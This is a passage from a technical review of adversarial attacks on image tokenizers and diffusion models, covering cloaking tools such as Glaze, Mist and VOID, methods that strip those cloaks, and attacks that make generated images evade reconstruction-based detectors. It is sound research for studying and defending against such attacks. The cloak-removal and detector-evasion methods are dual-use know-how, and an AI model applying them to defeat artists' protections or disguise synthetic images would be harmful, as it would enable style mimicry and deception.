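| Retrained encoder | 0.720 | 0.125 |
| Retrained decoder | 0.869 | 0.104 |
| Retrained encoder and decoder | 0.870 | 0.125 |

Retraining the decoder cannot help the token path, because the linear classifier does not use the decoder. Pixel noise helped on both paths for MedITok and UniTok but made almost no difference for VQ-16 and FSQ. These scores come from an attack that did not account for the noise, but an adaptive attacker could do so by averaging the gradient over many random draws of it.

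Adaptive attacks used straight-through gradients to target the reconstruction path. They reduced the AUC of the models with retrained encoders, decoders or both to about zero. Only FSQ kept some accuracy, on some datasets. The supervised attack also reduced the voting defence to zero.

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from hiding gradients, but the change in the attack's objective could more simply explain the collapse of at least the retrained encoder. That encoder had resisted the label-free objective used in its training, while the adaptive attack used the diagnosis and targeted the image classifier. The same kind of supervised attack had already destroyed the undefended reconstruction path.

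This failure does not contradict Bhagwatkar and colleagues' success with retrained encoders. They trained on all of ImageNet and computed new attacks throughout training, whereas the medical encoders learned from stored attacks on 128 images. They also measured accuracy on the token path, while the adaptive attacks in the medical study targeted the reconstruction path.

Unlike the other defences, voting over noisy runs comes with a mathematical guarantee that the answer stays the same within a certain radius of the input, but that answer can still be wrong. With FSQ, at least 98 per cent of the answers on chest X-rays and retinal photographs were certified as stable, but only half of those were correct, no better than guessing.

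## Stable Diffusion and pixel-space diffusion models

Stable Diffusion encodes a photograph much as an image tokenizer does, but runs a denoiser on the code before decoding it into a picture. If a faint perturbation ruins the result, either the encoder or the denoiser may be the cause. Researchers developed most attacks on these models to protect photographs and artworks from unauthorized editing or imitation, but their experiments also help show which component fails.

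Many of the experiments use SDEdit, an editing method that adds noise to an image up to a chosen step and then denoises it, often with a text prompt. Adding more noise gives the prompt more influence and preserves less of the original. A latent diffusion model applies SDEdit to the encoder's latent code for the image, while a pixel-space model has no encoder and applies it directly to the pixels.

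### Two losses

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, grouped the existing attacks by their losses. The semantic loss is the error that the denoiser makes when it predicts the noise:

L_S(x) = E ‖ε_θ(zₜ, t) − ε‖², with zₜ = √ᾱₜ enc(x) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here ε_θ is the denoiser, and E is the average over random steps t and noise ε. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to raise this error, which training lowers. Each update draws a new t and ε, so the attacker doesn't have to run the whole editing procedure.

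The textural loss ignores the denoiser and pulls the code towards that of another image y:

L_T(x) = −‖enc(x) − enc(y)‖²

This is the targeted latent attack that Kos and colleagues used on VAEs. Some attacks add the two losses. An end-to-end attack, which needs more computation, backpropagates through the editing procedure.

In a latent diffusion model, the perturbation has to pass through the encoder before it reaches the denoiser, even though the semantic loss appears to target the denoiser. The attacker can raise this loss by finding a slightly different latent code that confuses the denoiser, or by moving the code far from the original.

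### Evidence against the encoder

Xue and colleagues ran three tests to find out which of these happens. In the first, they normalised both spaces and compared the largest change to any latent value with the largest change to any pixel value. The latent change could be ten times as large for attacks using either loss or both.

This ratio measures steepness only roughly. One latent number in Stable Diffusion summarises at least 192 values (8 by 8 pixels in three colours). Even an orthonormal transform like JPEG's can turn a change of 0.01 in each of 192 values into a change of 0.14 in a single coefficient. Normalising may remove part of this effect. The result shows that the codes move a long way by the normalised measure, but it doesn't show that the encoder has a singular value of ten.

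In the second test, Xue and colleagues passed the altered images through the encoder and decoder without any denoising. The reconstructions had the same flaws as the edits, such as garish colours, blurring or the pattern of the target image. The flaws could therefore appear in the edits without any error in the denoiser, because its input already encoded a spoiled picture.

The third test removed the encoder from the attack. Xue and colleagues perturbed the latent code directly, with an l∞ budget of 0.5, nearly ten times the normalised pixel budget, and tried to raise the semantic loss. The denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable to them by eye, and they suspected that the random noise in the denoiser's input protects it.

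The gradient of the semantic loss contains the prediction error, the denoiser's Jacobian and the encoder's Jacobian. They also found that leaving out the denoiser's Jacobian halved the computing time and memory without weakening the attack. Reversing the attack to lower the semantic loss still spoiled the edits by blurring them. If the damage came from the denoiser's errors, lowering those errors should have improved the edits.

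### Models without an encoder

If the encoder is the weak part, a diffusion model without one should be harder to attack. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) tested this by using the semantic loss to attack three latent and three pixel-space models. The table shows the FID of SDEdit's results, where a higher score means worse images.

| Model | Type | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
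| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-256 | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF-I | Pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF-II | Pixel | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The fairest comparison is between DiT-256 and Guided Diffusion, because both were trained on ImageNet and generate 256 by 256 pixel images. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the FID rose by 89 for DiT-256 and by 1 for Guided Diffusion. DiT-256 uses a transformer as its denoiser, so a transformer denoiser doesn't protect a model that has an encoder in front of it.

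The DeepFloyd results are harder to interpret. IF-I works on images of 64 by 64 pixels, where the same l∞ budget limits the perturbation to an eighth of the l2 norm possible at 512 by 512. Its edits scored badly even without an attack. IF-II enlarges a small picture to 256 by 256 pixels and receives the small picture as a second input, which the attack did not change. That input may have reduced the perturbation's effect.

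Xue and Chen also compared each edit with its original image, and at 16/255 the similarity score for Guided Diffusion fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. This comparison is useful because FID compares whole sets of images, so it could stay low even if an attack produced clean pictures of the wrong thing.

They then tried an end-to-end attack and an improved targeted attack on the pixel-space models, and neither worked. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, a later version of the work, adds that attacks designed for pixel-space models also failed.

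### Why a denoiser might resist

Xue and Chen attribute the difference to how the two networks are trained. The denoiser trains on images with every level of Gaussian noise, so it becomes robust to disturbed inputs, while the encoder trains on clean images. Editing also adds fresh noise to the denoiser's input, and this noise mixes with the perturbation.

A simple Gaussian case shows how learning to remove noise can make a network less sensitive. Suppose the data have mean 0 and standard deviation s along some direction, and the noisy input mixes image and noise equally (ᾱₜ = 0.5). The best estimate of the clean data then keeps a fraction s²/(s² + 1) of any change to the original image along that direction, which is half when s = 1 but only about one part in 10,000 when s = 0.01. The encoder of a linear flow instead stretches a change along the direction with s = 0.01 a hundredfold. An ideal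 denoiser for such data therefore suppresses faint patterns that natural images rarely contain but many attacks use.

Real images don't follow a single Gaussian distribution, though. If the data form two clusters, a small shift near the midpoint can change which cluster the denoiser moves the image towards. A trained network also only approximates the ideal denoiser. Resistance to random noise doesn't guarantee resistance to a chosen perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues found with classifiers.

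An adversarial perturbation can remain detectable after the noise is added. Halfway through the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, ᾱₜ is roughly 0.08. In a 256 by 256 RGB image scaled from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 16 brightness steps then shrinks to about 0.035 per value, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.96. The noise hides the perturbation in any single pixel. But if the perturbation changes all 196,608 values by the full amount, its l2 length is nearly 16, while the noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.96. A network tuned to that direction could easily detect the perturbation. The denoiser's resistance must therefore depend on what it has learned to ignore, as well as on the noise.

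### Attacks on the denoiser's features

In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. They attacked one module at a time, altering the input image to change that module's output as much as possible. The table shows some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIP score measures how well the edited picture matches the prompt, so a lower score means a more successful attack.

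| Module attacked | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.74 | 167.9 |
| None, random noise added | 34.18 | 179.0 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 172.5 |
| Denoiser: cross-attention | 34.48 | 171.3 |
| Denoiser: self-attention | 32.37 | 206.2 |
| Denoiser: ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 206.3 |

ResNet blocks are groups of convolutional layers with a shortcut that adds each block's input to its output. Attacking them did the most damage by both measures, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that these blocks are the model's most vulnerable component.

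However, the encoder result looks too weak. By FID, the attack did less harm than random noise, whereas the attacks in Xue and Chen's experiments severely damaged the same model's edits. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues used only 15 updates. They also set the editing strength to 0.7, so denoising began from a code that was mostly noise. The prompt then determined much of the picture, and a picture can match its prompt even if the attack has spoiled its colours or texture.

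More importantly, the attack on the ResNet blocks still changed the input image, so the perturbation reached the denoiser through the encoder. The experiment shows that the denoiser's features make a good loss, but not that the denoiser amplifies small changes to its own input. As with the combined metric of a VAE, an attack on later features can find the encoder directions that do the most harm downstream, which a latent attack may miss. The encoder can therefore be the part that amplifies small changes most, even if attacking it alone is not the best strategy.

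The results also varied with the type of editing. When Stable Diffusion had to keep the main object and repaint everything around it, attacking the encoder reduced the CLIP score from 34.4 to 33.04, slightly more than attacking the ResNet blocks, which reduced it to 33.44.

A stronger challenge comes from Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024), who attacked models with no encoder in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*. These models use a U-Net as their denoiser, a network that shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with connections that carry detail straight across. The attack works in four steps:

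1. Add the same amount of noise to the original and the altered image.
2. Run the denoiser on both and record the features in its middle block, where the image is smallest.
3. Change the altered image to increase the distance between the two sets of features.
4. If the altered image has drifted too far from the original, pull it back.

Step 4 uses distances between image-classifier features instead of an l∞ budget. In a second version, Shih and colleagues changed the image's latent code in a separate autoencoder and decoded it after each update, to make the alterations look more natural. Both versions disrupted edits by models trained on churches, cats and celebrity faces. Perturbations made for the church model also worked on a model trained on bedrooms.

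The studies differ in almost everything that determines whether an attack counts as successful:

| Study | What the attack changes | Limit on the input change | Main test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Chen | Noise-prediction error | l∞, up to 16/255 | Quality of the edits, by FID |
| Zhang and colleagues | Output of one module | l∞, 0.1 | Match between edit and prompt |
| Shih and colleagues | Middle features of the denoiser | Distance in a classifier's features | Difference from the normal edit |

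Shih and colleagues compared each edit of a perturbed image with the edit of the unaltered image, using the same random noise for both. This test detects any change the perturbation causes in the edit, even when the result is a clean picture of something else. A limit on classifier features also allows changes that an l∞ budget would forbid, such as a large change of colour in a small area.

The earlier finding held when Shih and colleagues attacked their pixel-space models with the semantic loss and projected gradient descent. The edits changed little, even though the altered inputs looked much worse. When they replaced the usual budget with their own constraint, the semantic loss did more damage than their new attack, but it also drastically degraded the input. They acknowledge that their altered images still look worse than those used against latent diffusion models. Pixel-space models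 can therefore be attacked, but doing so seems to require a more visible change to the input.

The version with an autoencoder fits the Gaussian example well. A decoder trained on photographs tends to produce changes that natural images might contain, and a denoiser can't suppress those without erasing real content. But the version without an autoencoder worked slightly better, so natural-looking changes can't be the whole explanation.

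### Did noisy gradients weaken the attacks?

The denoiser resisted most attacks that used the semantic loss, possibly because the attacks searched poorly. Xue and colleagues observed that gradients through the denoiser were weak and unstable. Each update uses only a few random steps and noise draws, so successive gradients may point in different directions. An end-to-end attack avoids the indirect loss but needs a lot of memory. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) needed up to 25 gigabytes to track the gradient through just five denoising steps of a small pixel-space model. They also warn that gradients can vanish or explode over so many layers, so a failed end-to-end attack is weak evidence of robustness.

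Averaging the gradient over many noise draws only partly solves the attacker's problem. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines this for diffusion models that clean images by adding and removing noise. Averaging gave better gradient estimates than a single draw. But the model uses fresh noise when it processes the finished image, and the averaged gradient matched the gradient for that draw only slightly better than a gradient from another draw did. The paper compares this to attacking one model with perturbations made for another.

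Noise therefore hinders the attacker in two ways. During the search for a perturbation, it makes the gradient unreliable, which more computation can partly correct. When the model is later used, the attacker can't know the noise in advance. This would protect the model even from a perfect search, though a perturbation that works for most noise draws could still succeed.

In September 2025, Yang and colleagues also tested the denoiser without the encoder. They attacked Stable Diffusion while fine-tuning it on photographs of a person, which teaches the model to draw that person in new scenes. They perturbed the photographs' codes directly, without using the encoder's gradients, and trained on the altered codes. The attack lost most of its effect, and the fine-tuned model produced pictures much like those the decoder returned for the altered codes.

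This agrees with Xue and colleagues' third test, but Yang and colleagues' latent budget was only 16/255, or about 0.06. The encoder would turn a pixel perturbation of that size into a much larger change in the latent code. If the two studies used the same scale, Xue and colleagues' test was harder, with a budget of 0.5. Even the small latent changes altered the style of the decoded pictures in Yang and colleagues' examples, so the decoder was somewhat sensitive to them.

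In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues examined where the perturbation affects a pixel-space denoiser. They attacked 200 images with the semantic loss and compared the output of every U-Net block for the original and altered versions. The outputs hardly differed in the downsampling blocks or the middle block. The difference peaked partway through the upsampling blocks and then subsided. They suggest that skip connections from the early blocks, which the perturbation had barely affected, corrected the later ones.

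This helps explain why Shih and colleagues' attack succeeded when the others failed. The semantic loss left the middle block almost unchanged, while Shih and colleagues deliberately changed that block's features. The choice of loss therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the noise in the gradient. The comparison isn't exact, because Yang and colleagues measured the blocks only over the 100 least noisy steps, while Shih and colleagues edited from step 500.

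### The geometry of the latent space

The experiments on β-VAEs suggest that Stable Diffusion's encoder might be steep because its KL penalty is weak. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) lists a KL weight of one millionth for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. This weight isn't directly comparable with the β of 1 to 10 in the small VAEs, because the reconstruction losses may be on different scales, but such a weak penalty probably does little to smooth the encoder.

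Rao and colleagues studied the decoder, and for a different purpose. They wanted to know which training images a latent diffusion model memorises. For a code z, they computed the decoder's Jacobian J and defined its local distortion as

distortion(z) = √det(JᵀJ) = σ₁ · σ₂ · σ₃ · …

where the σ are the singular values. If a two-dimensional code has singular values of 3 and 2, the decoder turns a tiny square in latent space into a patch with six times the area. A real code has thousands of dimensions, so Rao and colleagues estimated the distortion from the 20 largest singular values.

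They then ran membership inference attacks, which test whether a particular image was in the training set. Their main attack uses the size of the noise that the denoiser predicts for the image's code. When they divided the images into four groups by distortion, the attack generally worked better on groups with higher distortion. The gap was large on CIFAR-10 and small on CelebA, where the distortion was nearly the same for every face. On ImageNet, the order of the groups changed at the least noisy steps.

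The decoder also stretches some latent coordinates more than others. For each image, Rao and colleagues discarded the 40 per cent of coordinates that had the least influence on the decoded picture and repeated each attack using the rest. This improved all four attacks on all six datasets, with average gains in AUC of about 1 to 3 percentage points. In one test on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on everyday photographs, the share of training images identified at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent rose from 29.8 to 49.4 per cent. Discarding coordinates at random did not give this improvement.

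The result is surprising because the denoiser learns only from the codes, without using the decoder. Rao and colleagues think the autoencoder shapes the distribution of codes, which affects what the denoiser memorises. But distortion also tends to be higher for images with fine detail (its correlation with high-frequency content was 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet), and these images may be easier to memorise. The experiment doesn't rule this out because it didn't change the decoder's geometry while keeping the images the same.

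These measurements don't directly identify the directions an attacker would use. High distortion in the decoder may just make up for an encoder that shrinks natural changes, and an off-manifold perturbation can use input directions that the decoder's Jacobian doesn't reveal. The study does show that stretching varies widely between images and between latent coordinates, so a single figure for the whole latent space, such as the tenfold change, leaves out much of the geometry.

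### Editors with transformer denoisers

Newer image editors use the original photograph differently. FLUX.1 Kontext encodes it as reference tokens and places them beside the noisy tokens of the picture it is generating. A transformer processes both together with the tokens of the written instruction. In each block, attention determines how much each token draws on every other. For each token of the new picture, the attention weights on the instruction, the new picture and the reference add up to 1.

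Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, attacked this editor and a second one, FIBO Edit, with a budget of 12/255. They compared four losses:

- The encoder attack pulls the photograph's code towards that of a plain grey image.
- The prediction attack raises the transformer's error in generating an edit, much like the semantic loss.
- The suppression attack, from Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) in *DeContext as Defense*, lowers the share of attention that the new picture gives to the reference.
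- The copying attack raises that share in the first few blocks, so that the editor reproduces the photograph and ignores the instruction.

A vision-language model judged whether each edit succeeded. The table shows the edit success rates for 20 portraits and 30 full-body pictures, with 15 instructions each.

| Attack | FLUX, portraits | FLUX, full body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
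| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Encoder | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Prediction | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| Suppression | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Copying | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

The encoder attack hardly affected the success rate, although its perturbations were about as large as the others. On full-body pictures, however, it lowered a face-recognition score for similarity to the original person from 0.78 to 0.57 with FLUX and from 0.84 to 0.46 with FIBO. The judge was supposed to reject edits that changed the person's identity, so the success rate may understate the damage.

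These results weaken the idea that moving the code is enough to ruin an edit. They don't show that the new encoders are robust, because every attack in the table still reaches the transformer through the encoder. The grey target may move the code in directions that have little effect on the transformer, while the attention losses move it in more harmful ones. FLUX's encoder may also be less sensitive to small changes in the image than Stable Diffusion's, and success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

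To test whether attention controls copying, Abdel Magid and colleagues changed it directly in FLUX, without perturbing the image. When they removed all attention to the reference, the editor still followed the instruction. When they directed all attention to it in several early blocks, the output became a copy of the photograph, or plain black if the reference was black. The attack showed the same asymmetry when applied to those early blocks. Lowering attention to the reference reduced the success rate on full-body pictures only from 81.6 to 80.7 per cent, while raising it reduced the rate to 5.1 per cent. The suppression attack in the table did better because it targets later blocks.

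*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes Flux-Guard, which protects faces from these editors by perturbing the code and also steering the path that generation follows from noise to image.

The design of these editors may also explain why attacks on the transformer work. SDEdit adds noise to the photograph's code before passing it to the denoiser, but FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit add noise only to the picture they are generating. The denoiser receives the reference tokens without added noise, so neither the noise nor its training on noisy inputs protects them directly. GenCast, a diffusion model for weather forecasting that researchers have also attacked successfully, receives its observations without added noise too.

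## Image cloaking and reconstruction-based detectors

Anyone can copy a portrait or a painting from the web and load it into an image editor. The owner can't prevent this, but can alter the picture before posting it so that the editor fails. This practice, called cloaking, reverses the usual roles, because the owner uses the adversarial perturbation as protection and the copier has to defeat it.

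Three well-known tools work mainly by moving the picture's latent code. Xue and Chen and Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, describe them as follows:

- PhotoGuard pulls the code towards that of an unrelated target image. A slower version attacks the whole editing procedure.
- Mist uses a repeating pattern as its target and also raises the denoiser's prediction error.
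- Glaze moves the code of a painting so that it decodes to a picture in a different style.

Glaze is meant to stop style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes a generator on a few of an artist's works and then produces new pictures in the same style. By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and a related tool, NightShade, more than 8.8 million times, according to the project page of LightShed, a method for removing such cloaks. The number of users is probably much smaller.

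### Cleaning a cloaked picture

The owner of a picture has to cloak it before publishing it and can't change the cloak afterward. Someone who copies the picture can try one method after another to defeat the cloak, or wait for a better one.

Xue and Chen found that pixel-space diffusion models resist most attacks, so they used one to clean cloaked pictures. Their method, PDM-Pure, shrinks the picture, adds a little noise, removes the noise with DeepFloyd IF and enlarges the result. They tested it on AdvDM, a cloak that uses only the semantic loss, at a budget of 16/255. The cloak raised the FID of later edits from 166 to 297, and PDM-Pure brought it back to 161. The table gives the FID after other cleaning methods, where 166 again means no damage. GrIDPure cleans overlapping patches with a smaller pixel-space model.

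| Cleaning method | AdvDM | PhotoGuard | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 375 | 372 |
| JPEG compression | 296 | 359 | 351 |
| Latent diffusion model | 300 | 385 | 380 |
| Cropping and resizing | 210 | 295 | 289 |
| GrIDPure | 200 | 220 | 230 |

Cropping and resizing alone removed about two thirds of AdvDM's effect. PDM-Pure also resizes the picture, so some of its success may come from resizing rather than from the denoiser. A good FID also doesn't guarantee that each picture kept its fine brushwork.

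### The user study

Hönig and colleagues asked people to judge the results. They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a cloak that targets the denoiser, against four ways of removing a cloak:

- adding random noise
- adding noise and removing it with Stable Diffusion XL, a latent diffusion model
- adding noise and then enlarging the picture with an upscaling model
- an improved version of IMPRESS, which adjusts a picture until it agrees with its own reconstruction

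For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked works and generated pictures for ten prompts. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then compared these pictures with ones from a model fine-tuned on the uncloaked works. In separate questions, the raters chose which picture looked better and which captured the artist's style better. If a method removed the cloak completely, raters should choose each model's picture about half the time.

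Hönig and colleagues concluded that a copier could easily bypass all three tools, and that the best resulting imitations were as good as those made from uncloaked art. Their raters were not artists, because most of the artists they approached did not want to join a study that exposed the tools' limits. They argue that lay opinion still matters because lay people buy art.

Glaze also proved fragile when nobody tried to remove it. Artists cannot control which script a copier uses to fine-tune a model, and the protection became much weaker when Hönig and colleagues used a standard public script instead of the one Glaze's developers had used in their evaluation.

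Glaze's developers had earlier criticised IMPRESS for performing poorly on contemporary artists and for being evaluated with automatic scores. The user study addressed both objections. After Hönig and colleagues told them about the results, the developers released Glaze 2.1, which protects against the attacks in the study. The main experiments used version 1.1.1, and Hönig and colleagues found later updates of Glaze and Mist similarly ineffective. A patch against known attacks may help for a while, but it doesn't protect pictures that are already online, and a copier can look for a new attack.

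LightShed (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detects whether a picture carries a known kind of cloak, learns the typical perturbation from public examples, and removes it, without needing a general model of what pictures look like. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed recognised pictures cloaked with NightShade 99.98 per cent of the time. That accuracy is possible only if the perturbations on different pictures have a lot in common.

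### Changing the model

The owner also has to guess which model the copier will use. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) made six kinds of cloak against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on 2,100 edits. They built two cleaners to remove the cloaks. VAE-Trans passes the picture through an autoencoder whose encoder is trained to encode noisy pictures as if they were clean. EditorClean adds noise, then uses a transformer-based editor to reproduce the picture without the noise.

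The table uses FID to compare edits of cleaned pictures with edits of the untouched originals. The last column shows how much each cleaner damages uncloaked pictures.

| Cleaning method | PhotoGuard | Mist | DiffusionGuard | No cloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 71.8 | 53.5 | – |
| JPEG compression | 47.4 | 47.2 | 28.7 | 14.4 |
| GrIDPure | 38.7 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| VAE-Trans | 33.7 | 33.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
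| EditorClean | 33.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that EditorClean gave the best edits overall. But GrIDPure's scores are almost the same with and without a cloak, so by this measure it removed the cloaks completely and caused the remaining damage itself. EditorClean does less damage, but it left part of PhotoGuard's effect (33.9 compared with 19.3). Adding more noise beforehand lowered that score to 26.0. The cloaks in the table had a budget of 16/255. At 8/255, a more realistic level for pictures meant for display, EditorClean lowered the PhotoGuard score to 20.5.

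EditorClean also restored style mimicry. When a generator learned an artist's style from uncloaked works, a classifier recognised the style in 99.7 per cent of the new pictures. Cloaking the works with Mist at a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 0.7 per cent, and EditorClean raised it back to 99.3 per cent. Even JPEG compression raised it to 90.3 per cent, although compression had barely helped against Mist in Xue and Chen's editing test, which used twice the budget.

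Switching models without cleaning the pictures gave mixed results. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a very similar autoencoder, PhotoGuard still scored 67.5 and Mist 68.0. But judging from a few published examples, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro, Seedream, Qwen-Image and Step1X-Edit edited the cloaked pictures about as well as clean ones. When Zhao and colleagues made new cloaks against Step1X-Edit, however, its edits failed badly, with FIDs between 118 and 126.

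### Cloaks that target the cleaner

In September 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced AntiPure, which attacks the purifier instead of the generator. It raises the purifier's prediction error and strengthens the fine detail, which the purifier controls least, in each small patch of the output. It also makes the purifier's predictions for different noise levels more alike, so that the purifier removes noise less effectively.

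Photographs of faces were cloaked, cleaned with GrIDPure, and then used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. The table shows the quality of the generated faces, measured by FID, and their similarity to the real person, measured by a face-recognition model. When the photographs were neither cloaked nor cleaned, the FID was 37.4 and the similarity was 0.694.

| Purification steps | FID: Anti-DreamBooth | FID: AntiPure | Similarity: Anti-DreamBooth | Similarity: AntiPure |
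|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 124.6 | 54.5 | 0.602 | 0.636 |
| 20 | 84.8 | 60.0 | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| 40 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 0.639 | 0.599 |

More cleaning weakened the older cloak but strengthened AntiPure. After 40 steps, the two FIDs were almost equal. Yang and colleagues didn't report results for uncloaked faces after purification, and GrIDPure damages clean pictures too, so much of the remaining FID may come from the cleaning. The lower similarity is better evidence that AntiPure survived, but 0.599 is not far below 0.694. Yang and colleagues think it isn't feasible to completely distort a face after purification, and aim only for artefacts that let people recognise a fake.

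In tests, AntiPure worked against the purifier it was built to attack. It assumes full access to that purifier, and the experiments varied the generator but not the purifier. A copier who uses a different purifier might therefore defeat it.

### VOID

Earlier cloaks that target the encoder mostly aim to shift the mean of the Gaussian it outputs. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the standard deviation instead, so that random noise swamps the code. It also weakens guidance, the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the text prompt, which normally steers the picture towards the prompt. VOID restricts the perturbation to the more textured half of the picture, where people are less likely to notice it.

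At a budget of 8/255, VOID's average FID over five datasets and six copying methods was 365. The best of 24 earlier cloaks reached 113, Mist 96, Glaze 94 and PhotoGuard 28, while random noise scored 14. Part of VOID's lead comes from the test settings. The editing tests added noise up to step 700 of 1,000, where only about a fifth of a shift in the latent code remains. In a separate test, raising the noise limit from step 100 to step 900 cut the score of ACE, an earlier cloak, from 168 to 10, while VOID's rose from 286 to 306.

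The next table shows FIDs after several countermeasures. DiffShortcut is a countermeasure designed around the way cloaks disrupt fine-tuning.

| Countermeasure | VOID, editing | VOID, fine-tuning | ACE, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 417 | 220 |
| Random noise | 205 | 313 | 210 |
| Smoothing | 162 | 245 | 73 |
| Upscaling | 168 | 304 | 192 |
| Improved IMPRESS | 176 | 296 | 153 |
| DiffShortcut | 113 | 163 | 88 |

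VOID kept much of its effect in every row, though DiffShortcut removed more than half of it. In a stronger adaptive test, Qiu and colleagues retrained the whole editing model, including the encoder, to reproduce the cloaked picture. This took about two hours on a large processor and lowered the FID to 247, but the results were still badly blurred. Adding a penalty that pulled the encoder's standard deviations towards 1 lowered the FID to 219. The test with this penalty may not be the hardest one, because Stable Diffusion's very weak KL penalty normally lets the standard deviations stay far below 1. The noise added by larger standard deviations also reaches the picture only if the editor draws a random code instead of using the mean.

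VOID was weaker on newer editors with transformer denoisers, scoring 105 on FLUX.1 Kontext and 87 on FLUX.2 Klein. These editors produced pictures with distorted colours and content, but the pictures did not collapse into noise. The main robustness tests also left out pixel-space diffusion models, the kind of cleaner that had worked best for Xue and Chen. VOID defeated cleaners built on latent diffusion models. When one of these was placed in front of an image classifier, the classifier's accuracy was 74.2 per cent under AutoAttack and 0.1 per cent under VOID, both at 4/255.

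Qiu and colleagues explain their choice of target by measuring how much the encoder can stretch a change to the input. For Stable Diffusion 1, they give a factor of 0.67 for the mean and 5.6 for the standard deviation. A factor below 1 can be consistent with the tenfold latent change that Xue and colleagues found, because a code has far fewer numbers than a picture, so each number can change more even when the total length of the change shrinks. If every value in a 512-by-512 colour picture changes by 0.01, a factor of 0.67 allows a change of about 0.047 in every number of the code. The exact maximum is also very hard to compute for such a large network, so the measured factors may miss the directions in which the encoder stretches changes the most.

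### What removal and transfer suggest about the geometry

If adding noise and denoising removes a cloak, the cloak probably lay off the data manifold, because denoisers tend to suppress patterns that natural images rarely contain. GrIDPure's nearly equal scores for cloaked and uncloaked pictures fit this explanation. But GrIDPure also changed clean pictures, so a denoiser can remove real detail too. A perturbation that survives denoising may still lie off the manifold. AntiPure's fine grid patterns are unusual in photographs, but they persist because they exploit weaknesses in the purifier.

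A cloak that fails on another model was probably tied to the steep directions of the encoder it targeted. The best evidence is that Step1X-Edit resisted cloaks made for Stable Diffusion but not cloaks made for itself. Its denoiser also differs from Stable Diffusion's, so the encoder may not be the only reason. VAE-Trans is a cleaner comparison because it changes only the encoder. The new encoder removed much of the cloaks' effect, even though it was trained on random noise and never on cloaks.

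In other experiments, cloaks did transfer. Xue and Chen's latent diffusion cleaner failed completely, which they attribute to cloaks working across latent diffusion models. The cloaks from Stable Diffusion 1.5 still worked on version 2.0, and VOID kept some effect on FLUX. Yet Hönig and colleagues cleaned pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, which is also a latent model. Similar encoders may share some of their steep directions, much as small networks with the same arrangement of features share weak directions. If so, cloaks would transfer better between more closely related encoders.

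### Detectors that rely on reconstruction

The same weakness can help someone pass off a generated picture as a photograph. A latent diffusion model's pictures come out of its decoder, so its autoencoder usually reconstructs them more accurately than it reconstructs real photographs. Some detectors, which need the autoencoder but no training, therefore encode and decode a picture and label it as generated if the reconstruction error is low.

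In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three such detectors. AEROBLADE uses the plain reconstruction error. HFI subtracts the error for a blurred copy, so the score depends mainly on fine detail. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. All three measured error with LPIPS, a distance between image features meant to match human perception.

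The attacker wants to raise the reconstruction error of a generated picture x with a small perturbation η. One method is the untargeted latent attack already used on VAEs and tokenizers. The other, the pixel attack, maximises the error itself:

LPIPS(x + η, dec(enc(x + η)))

The test used 100 real photographs and 300 generated pictures from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and altered only the generated ones. With a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC for distinguishing photographs from generated pictures fell to 0.5 or below for all three detectors. RDD tolerated slightly larger perturbations than the other two.

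The pixel attack was stronger because it accounts for both the encoder and the decoder, but it was also easier to see. At 3/255, its images had an LPIPS distance of about 0.38 from the originals, compared with 0.24 for the latent attack. Light JPEG compression restored a little of the detectors' accuracy, but heavier compression made them worse.

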